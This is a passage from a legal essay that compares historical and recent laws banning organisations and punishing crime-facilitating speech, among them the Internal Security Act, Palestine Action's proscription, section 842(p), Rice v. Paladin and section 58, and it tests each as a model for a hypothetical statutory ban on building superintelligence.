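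Once a registration order became final, members of a Communist-action organisation could not hold a non-elected federal job, work in a defence plant or apply for a passport, and the organisation had to label its mail and broadcasts as Communist. Truman had said in his veto message that registration was about as practical as "requiring thieves to register with the sheriff".

Section 4(a) applied to everyone, Communist or not. It set a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly agreeing with another person "to perform any act which would substantially contribute" to establishing a totalitarian dictatorship in the United States under foreign control. The Act defined such a dictatorship fairly carefully, as unrepresentative one-party rule that forcibly suppressed its opponents. But "any act" was too broad, because it included acts that were neither violent nor unlawful. Two people who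 agreed to print a newspaper or run a candidate for the city council could in principle commit the offence, if a jury thought their project would help enough. The accused certainly had to make the agreement knowingly, but it was much less clear whether they also had to know that the act would help establish a dictatorship, or want it to.

Congress added that the subsection did not apply to "the proposal of a constitutional amendment", which suggests it thought section 4(a) might otherwise cover peaceful political activity. The exception did little to narrow the offence because it protected only the proposal. A person could safely draft an amendment, but those who then held meetings and raised money for it would be safe only if a court read the exception broadly.

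An AI bill that borrowed this wording would have the same defect. If it made it a crime to agree to perform any act that would substantially contribute to building superintelligence, two professors who agreed to write a paper on cheaper training methods might well be guilty. An exception for people who proposed repealing the ban would not help them.

The Internal Security Act also had a savings clause, a provision that exempts certain protected activity from a statute. Under Section 1(b), nothing in the Act was to be read to "limit or infringe upon freedom of the press or of speech" as guaranteed by the Constitution. The clause gave speakers no protection beyond what the Constitution already gave them. A printer could not use it to work out which pamphlets were safe to print, and one who guessed wrong would still have to litigate the constitutional question.

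A second savings clause, section 4(f), was more specific but still protected less than a reader would expect. It provided that membership of a Communist organisation was not in itself a violation of section 4 "or of any other criminal statute". Scales argued that this had repealed the Smith Act's membership clause, and four justices would have ruled for him. The majority answered that the older clause, as Harlan read it, punished active membership with criminal intent, so it did not punish membership in itself.

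Court rulings made most of the Act unenforceable over the next decade. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the Board's order that the Communist Party must register, but postponed the question of self-incrimination. The party still refused, so the Board ordered individual members to register. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965) the justices unanimously set those orders aside on self-incrimination grounds, because a member who registered would be admitting to membership, which prosecutors could use against him under the Smith Act. Section 4(f) barred prosecutors from offering the registration as evidence, but not from using it as a lead to find other evidence.

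The Court had already struck down the passport ban in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), a case brought by Herbert Aptheker, a historian who edited the party's theoretical journal, and Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, the party's chair. Under the Act, a member who applied for a passport committed a crime whether or not she knew the party's aims, and whatever her reason for travelling. Justice Arthur Goldberg gave the example of a member who wanted to read rare manuscripts in the Bodleian Library at Oxford. The majority held that the ban restricted the freedom to travel too broadly.

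*United States v. Robel* (1967) concerned a provision that barred Communist Party members from working in defence plants. Eugene Robel, a party member, was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard. Prosecutors charged him with staying in his job after the Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard a defence facility. Chief Justice Earl Warren held the provision overbroad because it treated active and passive members alike, ignored whether a member agreed with the party's unlawful aims, and covered every job in the plant, sensitive or not. He accepted that Congress could keep likely saboteurs out of sensitive positions. The decision rested on the First Amendment, so Robel would have won even if Congress had never written the savings clause.

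In 1968 Congress replaced registration with a public list of organisations and members, and the Board closed in 1973. A separate part of the Act allowed the government to detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency, but no president used it and Congress repealed it in 1971. Section 4(a) remained law until 1993. Prosecutors seem never to have obtained a conviction under it, so no court had to decide how far "any act" extended.

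### Banning a party by name

In 1954 Senator Hubert Humphrey, a liberal Democrat, proposed making Communist Party membership a crime. The Eisenhower administration objected that no member would register if doing so led to prison, the same conflict that later defeated the registration requirement in *Albertson*. Congress passed a compromise, the Communist Control Act, which declared the party the instrument of a conspiracy, stripped it of the rights and privileges of a legal body, and applied the 1950 Act's penalties to people who knowingly belonged to it.

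The Communist Control Act also listed the evidence a jury should consider in deciding whether someone was a member, including financial contributions and preparing pamphlets, books or "any other type of publication" for the party's objectives. A person's writing could therefore be used as evidence of membership. The government almost never used the Act. A federal court in Arizona held in 1973 that excluding the party from the ballot was unconstitutional, but the U.S. Supreme Court never ruled on the Act as a whole, and parts of it are still in the U.S. Code.

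Australia had gone further four years earlier. Robert Menzies won the December 1949 election after promising to ban the Communist Party, and his government's Communist Party Dissolution Act 1950 dissolved the party by name and confiscated its property. Anyone who knowingly carried on as a member faced five years in prison. The government could also declare that a person was a Communist and a threat to national security, which barred them from federal employment and from office in certain unions. Anyone who denied being a Communist after such a declaration had to prove that they were not one.

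The Australian Parliament can legislate only on subjects listed in the constitution, and communism is not one of them, so the drafters relied mainly on the power over defence. Nine recitals at the start of the Act asserted, among other things, that the party was preparing to seize power by force and planned sabotage in vital industries. If those assertions were conclusive, banning the party was a defence measure.

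Australia's High Court struck down the whole Act by six votes to one in *Australian Communist Party v Commonwealth* (1951). Justice Edward McTiernan wrote that Parliament could not "recite itself" into power. Justice Wilfred Fullagar made the same point by saying that a power to make laws about lighthouses does not allow a law about anything the lawmaker considers to be a lighthouse. The Act did not define any dangerous conduct that a court could look for. It named the party and left the government to judge the danger posed by each declared person. Most of the judges accepted that the defence power could support such measures in a major war, but Australia was not then fighting a war on that scale. Chief Justice John Latham dissented because he thought judges had no way of assessing a threat to national security and should leave the question to Parliament.

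The decision rested on limits to federal power and did not create a right to join the Communist Party, as Australia has no constitutional bill of rights. Menzies therefore asked voters to change the constitution, which required a national majority and majorities in four of the six states. On 22 September 1951 the proposal failed, with 49.4 per cent of the national vote and majorities in three states.

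Fullagar's lighthouse example is relevant to AI bans. If a statute lets a minister prohibit any system he considers a superintelligence, or any organisation he considers to be working towards one, its scope depends on his opinion. It might still be valid in a country whose legislature has general powers, but a judge could not check the minister's decision against the facts, and a research group could not tell beforehand whether the statute applied to it.

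### Uniforms and private armies

In 1936 the British Parliament banned some of the methods of a dangerous party, Oswald Mosley's British Union of Fascists, but left the party legal. Its members had been marching through Jewish districts of east London in black uniforms. On 4 October 1936, at the Battle of Cable Street, huge crowds blocked one of the marches and fought the police who tried to clear a path. The Public Order Act 1936, which contained the bans, came into force the following January.

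Section 1 made it an offence to wear a uniform in public that signified association with a political organisation or the promotion of a political object. Section 2 covered quasi-military associations, which organised and trained or equipped their members to take over the functions of the police or the armed forces, or to use or display physical force for a political object. It also covered associations whose training or equipment gave people reasonable cause to fear the use of force. The offence applied to those who managed the association or organised and trained its members, so merely subscribing was not an offence. The section expressly allowed a reasonable number of stewards at meetings on private premises.

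The uniform ban worked quickly. Police won the early prosecutions, and Mosley's followers went back to marching in ordinary clothes. The movement survived, and in March 1937 it took about 23 per cent of the vote in one part of Bethnal Green. It was stopped in 1940, when the wartime government detained Mosley and hundreds of his followers without trial and banned the organisation. The 1936 Act was meant to stop intimidation on the streets, and it had some success at that without making anyone's politics illegal, though it failed to suppress fascism. It was still useful in 1962, when a court jailed the neo-Nazis Colin Jordan and John Tyndall under section 2 for running a small paramilitary group called Spearhead.

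The Act suited its target because the blackshirts had to be seen in their uniforms to frighten people. The same approach is much weaker against a group that hides its members and strikes at night, as the British government later said Palestine Action did.

### The ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action was a British group, founded in 2020, that tried to shut down the arms company Elbit Systems and businesses connected with it. On 20 June 2025, three of its activists broke into the RAF Brize Norton air base and damaged two military aircraft with spray paint. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed the same day that she would proscribe the group, that is, ban it as a terrorist organisation. The legal blogger obiterj (2026) records in *Palestine Action ~ judicial review* that the order put before Parliament named three organisations. Members of Parliament who wanted to ban the other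 two therefore had to ban Palestine Action as well.

The Court of Appeal's *Ammori v SSHD* (2026) sets out the law on proscribed organisations. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, the Home Secretary may proscribe an organisation if she believes that it is "concerned in terrorism". Terrorism includes serious damage to property that is done to advance a political cause and designed to influence the government or intimidate the public. Once a group is proscribed, it is an offence punishable by up to 14 years in prison to belong to it or claim to belong, to invite support for it, or to express an opinion supporting it while reckless about whether listeners will be encouraged to support it too. Publicly displaying an article that arouses reasonable suspicion of membership or support carries up to six months in prison.

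None of these offences requires the specific intent required in *Scales*. A member of a proscribed group is guilty even if he opposes its violence, unless he can show that he joined before the ban and has taken no part since. The display offence has an even weaker mental element. In a 2022 case about the flag of a Kurdish militant group, the UK Supreme Court held that a person can be guilty without knowing what the flag signifies.

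According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K.’s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026), police had used these powers to arrest more than 3,300 people at protests by mid-June 2026, many for holding signs that read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." Prosecutors had charged more than 700, but the courts had convicted none because the cases were on hold while the group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, challenged the ban.

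Three High Court judges in London ruled in her favour in February 2026. They accepted that some of the group's actions were terrorism, but concluded that these had not yet reached the "level, scale and persistence" that would justify such a serious interference with free expression and assembly. They also held that Cooper had broken her own policy by treating the ban's usefulness in disrupting the group as a reason to impose it. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

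In June five judges of the Court of Appeal reversed both findings. The summary issued with the judgment, *Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), attributes three terrorist incidents at factories in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol to the group. The judges relied heavily on the group's "Underground Manual", which advised small cells of trusted people on smashing property and avoiding detection. They thought the campaign was escalating, found no less intrusive measure that would have achieved the same result, and gave the Home Secretary wide latitude in assessing future risk. They recognised that the ban would have a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to support the Palestinian cause lawfully, but decided that the danger outweighed it. However, they rejected the government's argument that support for the group fell outside the European Convention on Human Rights altogether.

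Ammori took the case to the UK Supreme Court, where her barrister, Raza Husain, pointed out that officials had classed only three of the group's 385 actions as terrorism. According to Yeni Şafak's *Palestine Action challenges UK terror ban at Supreme Court*, he also argued that the ban had deterred journalists, academics and artists with no links to the group. The government replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody means to endanger life. The justices reserved judgment on 5 November 2026, and Jewish News' *Lifting Palestine Action ban would ‘re-arm sinister and dangerous movement’* reported that the ban would stay in place until they ruled.

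Ordinary criminal law could already punish the raiders. On 3 December 2026 a London court found eight people guilty of offences including criminal damage, burglary and violent disorder over the Kent raid of June 2024. TASR's *Skupina ľudí z Palestine Action je vinná z útoku na obranný podnik*, a Slovak agency report based on Reuters, reports that prosecutors estimated the damage at more than £1 million. The government can fairly say that a verdict two and a half years later does not stop a campaign in progress, and that only a ban cuts off recruits and money. But under a ban on membership, people holding signs in a public square are much easier to identify than members of covert cells, and they account for most of the arrests.

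### Australia's hate groups

On 14 December 2025 gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. A month later the Australian government published a draft bill that would make it an offence to publicly promote or incite racial hatred, and would let the government list "prohibited hate groups". The Attorney-General's Department's *Exposure Draft of the Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism Bill 2026* would make it a crime to direct, join, recruit for, train for, fund or support a listed group, with maximum penalties from seven to fifteen years in prison. Members would have a defence if they proved that they took all reasonable steps to leave as soon as practicable after learning that the group was listed.

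The government dropped the racial hatred offence, which would have punished individuals for their own words, before the vote because neither the conservative opposition nor the Greens would support it. Parliament passed the rest as two bills on 20 January 2026, one on criminal and migration law and the other on firearms and customs. The listing scheme remained, so people can still be punished for belonging to a listed group, even if the group was listed because of its words.

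The Parliamentary Library's *Exposure Draft Legislation* (2026) explains that, under the draft, a minister could recommend listing a group for advocating a hate crime as well as for committing one, and that the definition of hate crime included displaying a prohibited symbol. No conviction was needed, the group's conduct could predate the law, and the minister did not have to give the group a hearing. The listing had to be reasonably necessary to prevent harm, but "harm" included social and economic harm, a range the Library called strikingly broad.

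The draft had stronger safeguards than the 1950 Act. It named no organisation, and it required the minister to be satisfied on reasonable grounds, with written advice from the head of the security service and the agreement of the Attorney-General. A court could therefore review whether these requirements had been met. The constitutional scholar Anne Twomey, quoted by the Parliamentary Library, still doubted that such laws were wise or necessary, and was unsure whether today's High Court would be as strict as the judges of 1951.

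### The member

Suppose again that building superintelligence is a crime in the United States, and that someone pays thirty dollars a month to belong to a society that wants it built. The society publishes a magazine and lobbies to repeal the ban, while two of its officers secretly run an illegal training project in a rented data centre.

Under the *Scales* test, the member is innocent if she knows nothing about the project, or if she has heard rumours of it and remains a member for the magazine. To convict her, a prosecutor would have to show that the project was the society's and not just the work of two officers, and that she took an active part in the society, knew about the project and meant it to succeed. If the prosecutor could prove all this, an offence of conspiring to build superintelligence would probably already cover her. A separate membership clause would make the most difference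 against members whom nobody can connect with the project, but *Scales* protects those members.

Congress might instead pass a milder law barring the society's members from working in data centres. *Robel* is an obstacle to a blanket ban, because such a ban would also cover an electrician who never touches a model. A rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only sensitive jobs, such as guarding model weights, and judged applicants by their own conduct.

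In Britain the Home Secretary probably could not proscribe the society under the Terrorism Act 2000, because training an AI system is not in itself terrorism. Parliament could create a new power to ban organisations concerned in building superintelligence. If it copied the existing offences, the member would commit an offence by keeping up her subscription, and her neighbour might commit one by putting the society's poster in his window. The power would be even harder to apply to a company. A large AI developer employs accountants, cleaners and safety researchers, and the statute would have to state which of them "belong" to it.

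The Public Order Act offers a narrower model. Parliament could punish the people who manage or equip an association for a forbidden training run and leave subscribers alone. This would protect the member and still cover the two officers. However, an illegal training run is much harder to recognise than a political uniform, and an organisation equipped for a forbidden run may look just like one equipped for a permitted run. The offence would therefore have to depend on what the managers do with the machines, or on proof of what they plan to do. It would also leave open how to treat the member's thirty dollars, because even if she gives the money for the magazine, the officers can then spend other money on the data centre.

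## Offences of teaching and assisting

Teaching the society's two officers is harder to limit than giving them thirty dollars. A teacher can give the same lesson to thousands of people, most of whom will use it lawfully, and she cannot take it back from any of them. American legislatures have tried to separate criminal lessons from ordinary ones by the teacher's purpose, what she knows about her pupil, or whom the pupil works for. One British statute instead punishes the person who keeps notes of the lesson.

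### Why the incitement test fits badly

The *Brandenburg* test deals with speakers who urge others to break the law, but a bomb manual need not urge anything. Its instructions work even if the author sincerely asks readers never to use them.

In *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), the law professor Eugene Volokh explains the difference between advocacy and instruction by listing what a criminal needs. The criminal must want to commit the crime, know how to do it, and either expect to get away with it or not care. Advocacy affects the desire to commit the crime, usually slowly, and other people can argue against it. Instructions provide the knowledge at once, and Brandeis's remedy of "more speech" is not much use against them because counter-arguments can't make the reader forget what they have learned.

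Imminence is also a poor measure of the danger. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997) points out that someone who teaches a client in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April has helped commit fraud. If judges required imminence, nobody could be guilty of helping with a crime planned for months later.

American courts have generally avoided this result by treating such speech as part of the crime. A lookout who warns burglars that the police are coming uses only words, but the First Amendment does not protect him. The U.S. Department of Justice gives the example of an architecture professor, who may give a bank's blueprint to his students. But if he gives it to robbers to help them, and they rob the bank, he is guilty as an accomplice even if he copied it from a textbook. Even Justice Douglas, who wanted to protect the Communist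 leaders in *Dennis*, wrote that "the teaching of methods of terror" should not be protected.

### The federal law on bomb-making instructions

In April 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. The next month, a Justice Department official told a Senate subcommittee that, according to a news article, someone had posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet within hours of the attack. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to teach people how to make explosives, or to distribute information about making them, if the person "intends or knows" that it "will likely be used" for a crime. The Senate approved her amendment unanimously, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order to the Attorney General to study the problem. An attempt to restore the amendment failed by 51 votes to 48.

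The department's lawyers found a gap in the existing law. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit a crime, and an accomplice is guilty under the general federal statute only if someone commits the crime. With narrow exceptions, no federal law covered a person who handed out bomb instructions hoping to help a bomber, if the two had made no agreement and the bomber never acted.

One exception was a law on civil disorders, which punished anyone who taught the use of firearms or explosives while "having reason to know" that a pupil would use the lesson in a riot. Its literal wording could have covered a self-defence instructor with a few hot-tempered pupils. Two appeals courts had narrowed the law to avoid that result, and one expressly required intent or knowledge.

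The department supported Feinstein's aim but found a problem with her wording. In federal criminal law, a person usually "knows" that something will happen only if she is aware that it is practically certain. If a customer told a bookseller that he planned to blow up a post office, she might still doubt that he would do it, and a jury might have to acquit her. But if it were enough to foresee that some unknown reader would commit a crime, publishers of encyclopaedias would be guilty. The department therefore suggested asking whether the speaker knew what a particular recipient intended.

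Congress adopted that approach in 1999, in section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, the section applies to teaching or demonstrating how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, and to distributing information on the subject. A speaker commits the offence under paragraph (2)(A) if she intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence. Under paragraph (2)(B), she need only know that the person she is teaching intends to use it for one. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, and the prosecution need not show that anyone attempted the crime.

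The conduct element is very broad. It covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part, the manufacture or use" of an explosive, and the Congressional Research Service thought a court might extend it to advice on where to buy ingredients or how to escape afterwards. Chemistry teachers and mining engineers regularly share information about explosives, so they depend almost entirely on the mental element for protection.

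Paragraph (2)(A) also applies to a manual published to the general public, which raises a harder constitutional question than a private lesson. The U.S. Department of Justice admitted that such a publisher is not working with any reader, and that the same text published for innocent reasons may be just as dangerous. It relied on *Haig v. Agee* (1981), where the U.S. Supreme Court denied protection to a former CIA officer who had exposed agents abroad with the "declared purpose" of obstructing intelligence work, and concluded that a publisher with a proven criminal purpose could lose protection too. Prosecutors could use the manual's political passages to prove that purpose, even though the author could not be punished for the passages themselves.

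Volokh's article describes an early case in which a website operator named Austin pleaded guilty under paragraph (2)(A) in 2002. His plea meant that no appeals court had to decide whether the paragraph was constitutional. Prosecutions remain rare. TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, counted only 12 convictions under all of section 842 in fiscal year 2026, as of June, and most of that section concerns other explosives offences.

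### *Hit Man*

In 1993 James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry, hoping to inherit about $2 million that Trevor had received for injuries that left him paralysed. Perry prepared for the murders using a 130-page mail-order book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. The victims' relatives sued its publisher, Paladin Press, for aiding and abetting the murders.

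Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever the publisher's motives. For that purpose only, it conceded, among other things, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. It also maintained that it had sold the book to novelists, police officers and people who only fantasised about crime. The trial judge ruled for Paladin in 1996, relying on *Brandenburg*.

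The Fourth Circuit reversed that decision in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the appeals court thought the trial judge had misread *Brandenburg*, which protects abstract teaching about violence but not preparing people to commit it. The judges treated detailed instructions for murder as unprotected. They relied on Paladin's admission, but also thought a jury could infer criminal intent from Paladin's promotion of the book and from its contents, which were so narrow that the book was "effectively targeted exclusively to criminals".

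The Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal, which left this ruling in place, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Paladin settled in 1999, shortly before trial, and stopped selling the book. No jury decided what Paladin had actually intended, and few publishers will make the same admission again. *Rice* is therefore good authority that a publisher can be liable when its purpose of helping murderers is proven, but weaker authority on how a court should find that purpose when the publisher denies it.

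The settlement did not suppress the book either. Volokh found free copies on at least eight websites, some apparently posted by people who wanted only to protest censorship. A law that requires intent to help murderers would not cover those people.

### Helping a banned organisation lawfully

The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to give entirely peaceful lessons to the Kurdistan Workers' Party and the Tamil Tigers, which the US government had listed as foreign terrorist organisations. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, it hoped to train both groups in more effective political advocacy and to teach Kurdish militants to use international law to settle disputes. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give a listed group "material support", which includes money, training and expert advice.

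The statute defines training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge". A lecturer who described the history of the United Nations to members of the Tigers would probably not break the law, but one who showed them how to petition it would. The teacher is guilty only if she knows that the group is listed or that it engages in terrorism, but she need not want to further its violence.

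In June 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the law as it applied to this training. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a group taught to negotiate might use talks to buy time for new attacks, that its lawful work made it look more respectable, and that any support freed the group's own resources for violence. The last argument is the same as the one about the member's subscription. The plaintiffs asked the Court to require specific intent, as it had in *Scales*, but the majority refused because the material-support law did not punish membership.

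Roberts relied heavily on the difference between coordinated and independent speech. An American may write that the Tigers are right, and may even join them, but she may not provide a service under their direction or in coordination with them. Under the statute, people who act "entirely independently" of a listed group are not working under its direction or control. The statute also has a general savings clause, which forbids any application that would "abridge" First Amendment rights. Roberts cited this clause as evidence that Congress had taken the Constitution seriously, but it did not protect the lessons, because he had found that banning them did not violate the First Amendment. The specific provision did more for free speech, since an essayist could tell from it what she could safely do.

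Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, thought this distinction did not match the reasons given for it. If praise makes a terrorist group look legitimate, an independent essay may do so just as well as a coordinated one. He would have protected political teaching unless the teacher knew or intended that it would help the group's terrorism. Cole (2013), who had argued the case for the plaintiffs, wrote that the Court "appeared to retreat dramatically" from *Brandenburg* and *Scales*. By contrast, *Advising Terrorism* (Margulies 2011) presents the decision as an attempt to limit the skills available to such groups, and answers critics who had called it a new McCarthyism.

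Breyer is more convincing on legitimacy, but the majority is more convincing on practical help, because a coordinated lesson can meet a group's particular needs in a way that a public essay cannot. Roberts also said he was not deciding whether Congress could apply the same rule to domestic organisations, which matters here because most AI laboratories that a US statute might restrict are American.

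### "Encourages or induces"

Helaman Hansen made nearly $2 million by falsely telling hundreds of people living unlawfully in the United States that they could become citizens if American adults adopted them. A jury convicted him of fraud and of violating a federal law that applies to anyone who "encourages or induces" a noncitizen to enter or live in the country illegally. An appeals court struck that law down as overbroad because, in ordinary English, telling an undocumented friend how much you would miss her counts as encouraging her to stay.

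The U.S. Supreme Court read the law much more narrowly in 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for seven justices, held that the law covers only deliberately soliciting or facilitating specific acts that the speaker knows are illegal. The Court reasoned that lawyers had used "encourage" and "induce" for centuries to describe these offences, and that Congress had borrowed the words with their technical meaning. Facilitation in that sense means helping a wrongdoer with the intention of furthering the offence, so the friend is innocent.

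Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson replied in dissent that Congress had deleted "assist" and "solicit" from an earlier version, which suggested to her that it wanted a broader law. She also doubted that ordinary people would know the technical meaning. Barrett's reading protects more speech, but people without legal training would not find it in the statute. A drafter who wants this protection should state in the text that the offence requires intention and a specific crime, especially in Britain, where a court interpreting "facilitate" in the superintelligence bill would not have to follow *Hansen*.

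### Punishing the reader

Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind "likely to be useful" to someone carrying out or preparing a terrorist act. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online, and the maximum sentence is now 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and if the accused produces enough evidence to raise it, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

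British judges have excluded two kinds of document from section 58. In *R v K* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that the section doesn't cover a text which merely encourages terrorism, because the information must give practical assistance. This is almost the reverse of *Brandenburg*, since section 58 covers a dry technical manual but not a sermon urging an attack tonight. A later judgment, published by The National Archives, adds that the information must be of practical use to a terrorist "rather than of general use to any person", which excludes documents such as railway timetables that might help a bomber but that passengers also need.

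The judges in *K* had also, as the Court of Appeal later summarised it, allowed even a seriously criminal purpose to be a reasonable excuse so long as it was not terrorism. The House of Lords rejected this in March 2009, in the appeals of two men known as G and J. G, a prisoner with a mental illness, had collected terrorist information and said he wanted to "wind up" prison officers. Mental Health Law Online's *R v G; R v J* reports that the Lords required an objectively reasonable excuse, and that neither his illness nor his wish to annoy the officers was enough.

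The prosecution has to prove that the accused had the document, knew he had it and knew what kind of information it contained, but not that he had a terrorist purpose. This lets the police intervene before a plot exists, when purpose is hardest to prove, but a curious person must then satisfy others that his curiosity was reasonable. In 2017 a British student, Josh Walker, stood trial for having part of *The Anarchist Cookbook*, which he said he had printed for a university role-playing game. The jury acquitted him. Parliament amended the section in 2019 to state that journalism and academic research are reasonable excuses. This exemption is useful, but a researcher may still have to raise it after the police have seized her computer.

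### Volokh's analysis

Volokh defines crime-facilitating speech broadly, as any communication that, intentionally or not, gives some listeners information that makes it easier or safer for them to commit a crime or another legal wrong. This covers bomb manuals, a thriller with a realistic murder, a paper on a security flaw in an operating system, and a newspaper article that names a website full of pirated films. His first premise is that these cases have the same structure. If a court holds that *Hit Man* is unprotected because its publisher knew that some readers would misuse it, the same reasoning applies to the security paper.

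Volokh then argues that most of this speech has both good and bad uses, and that a publisher usually cannot tell which readers will use it for which. An account of how burglars defeat a lock helps burglars, but it also helps householders who can then buy a better lock. American judges also may not freely decide which speech is valuable enough to protect. They protect vulgar parody and praise of crime, and he fears that if they judged technical speech by its value, they would soon judge other speech the same way.

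Volokh rejects intent to help criminals as the test for punishing publication, because a text is equally useful to a criminal whatever its author wanted, and because jurors may guess an author's purpose from his politics. Protesters can also repost the text with an innocent purpose, and to stop them the government would have to punish publishers who merely knew the risk, including newspapers and textbook publishers.

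Volokh would therefore protect crime-facilitating speech, with three exceptions. He is confident only about the first, speech to one person or a small group whom the speaker knows to be likely to use it for crime. Here he would not require the speaker to have a criminal purpose, because a retired burglar who tells a friend how to open a safe, while begging him not to do it, helps just as much as one who wants a share. More tentatively, he would also deny protection to published information with almost no lawful use, such as other people's passwords, and to information that could cause extraordinary harm, "on the order of a nuclear attack or a plague".

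One objection to Volokh's test is that criminal law often treats identical acts differently according to purpose, as the *Criminal Damage Act 1971* does with possession of a hammer. A publisher who sets out to equip murderers is more blameworthy than a crime reporter, but the test would apparently protect *Hit Man*, whose publisher, Paladin, had conceded that purpose. Volokh's worry about juries is persuasive when an unpopular author denies any criminal purpose, but less so when the publisher has admitted one.

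The exception for extraordinary harm has a different weakness. Like Learned Hand's formula in *Dennis*, it depends heavily on how terrible the outcome would be, and people can link a great many facts to a terrible outcome. A paper on how a virus spreads might help someone start an epidemic, but vaccine researchers also need it to prevent epidemics. Volokh himself expects "serious definitional problems" and is nearly certain that some valuable speech would be lost.

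### One document, three destinations

An engineer writes ten pages on making an explosive used in quarries. She might post these same pages on a public website, email them to a man who has told her he plans to bomb a post office, or print them in a mining textbook.

| Rule | Public website | Email to the plotter | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement (*Brandenburg*) | No offence, because the text urges nothing | No offence, for the same reason | No offence |
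| Section 842(p) | Offence only if she intends a federal crime of violence | Offence, because she knows what he intends | Offence only if she intends a federal crime of violence |
| Civil liability (*Rice*) | Possible if she meant to help criminals and one used it | Likely if she meant to help him and he bombs the post office | None merely because misuse was foreseeable |
| Material support | No offence if she acts independently | Offence if she knowingly supplies a listed group through him | No offence if she acts independently |
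| "Encourages or induces", as read in *Hansen* | No offence without a specific crime in view | Offence if she means to further the bombing | No offence without a specific crime in view |
| Section 58 | She and readers who keep copies may need an excuse | She has no plausible excuse | Research is an excuse; teaching probably is too |
| Volokh's test | Protected unless an exception applies | Unprotected | Protected unless an exception applies |

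The email is an easy case if a court doesn't look for incitement. Under section 842(p), the engineer is guilty as soon as she sends it, whereas under the general law on accomplices she would be guilty only if the plotter committed the crime.

The rules differ much more in how they treat the website. Under section 842(p), her guilt depends on why she posted the document. If she wrote above it that she hoped someone would bomb a post office, a prosecutor would have good evidence of intent. A stranger who reposted the same ten pages to protest against her arrest would commit no offence, so a plotter could still read them.

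Most of the rules do not restrict the textbook. But if the plotter tells a bookseller what he intends and she sells him a copy, she may be guilty under paragraph (2)(B), even though the author and publisher are not.

### The teacher

If Congress made building superintelligence a crime and added a teaching offence modelled on section 842(p), a teacher could still explain training methods to an ordinary class. She would commit an offence if she intended a student to use those methods to build superintelligence, or if she taught someone privately after learning that he meant to do so.

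Her lecture to three hundred students is a harder case. If one of them tells her he is working on an illegal training run and she still gives next week's lecture, she is teaching someone whose intention she knows. An offence copied from paragraph (2)(B), read literally, would force her to expel him or cancel the lecture. Volokh's exception would not cover her, because it applies only to speech addressed to a few people the speaker knows are likely criminals. A drafter could avoid this by limiting the offence to help given individually to the known builder, including answers to his questions after class.

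Under a law modelled on material support, a minister might list organisations that were trying to build superintelligence. Anyone who trained them in a specific skill might then be guilty, even if she taught them to test a model for dangerous behaviour or stop it from escaping. Supporters could answer that such advice helps the organisation continue, as Roberts reasoned about lessons in negotiation. But the offence would deter the people best able to reduce the danger, so the statute would need an express exception for safety advice.

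Section 58 would be an even worse model, because the papers, code and lecture notes that might help someone build a dangerous system are also the ordinary materials of machine learning. Judges could exclude material of general use, but the offence would then cover little. Otherwise, every student would need an excuse for having her books.

Some supporters of a ban would rely instead on Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm to argue that no one should publish such lessons. They would have to show that the lesson itself could cause the catastrophe. A builder also needs computers, data and skilled staff, and a general course on training models supplies neither computers nor data. The case for a ban would be stronger if the lesson were a short, unpublished method that removed the last technical obstacle. Once the method was widely available, however, the U.S. Department of Justice's reasoning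 about bomb manuals would apply, and a ban on repeating the method would probably fail because the ban could no longer keep the information from anyone.

A law that covered only deliberate help and teaching known builders would leave nearly all teaching legal. It would also allow a teacher to post her entire course online, where a builder who had told nobody his plans could follow it.

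## Secret knowledge and the exemptions for research

To keep an online course from a builder who has told nobody his plans, a legislature would have to control the information itself, whoever holds it. Congress did this for nuclear weapons in 1946. For most other science, American governments have instead exempted research from their controls.

### Restricted Data

Most official secrets in the United States become secret when an official classifies them under rules that presidents set by executive order. Those rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, restricts information without an official having to classify it. It defines Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched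 uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them.

Information on these subjects is therefore secret from its creation, whoever produces it. James Goodale, the *New York Times*' general counsel during the Pentagon Papers case, explained in *‘Born Classified’* (1979) that the government need not show that it ever classified the information or that anyone leaked it. Read literally, the Act forbids a physics student who works out a bomb design on her own from showing it to her tutor if she has reason to believe that a foreign country will benefit.

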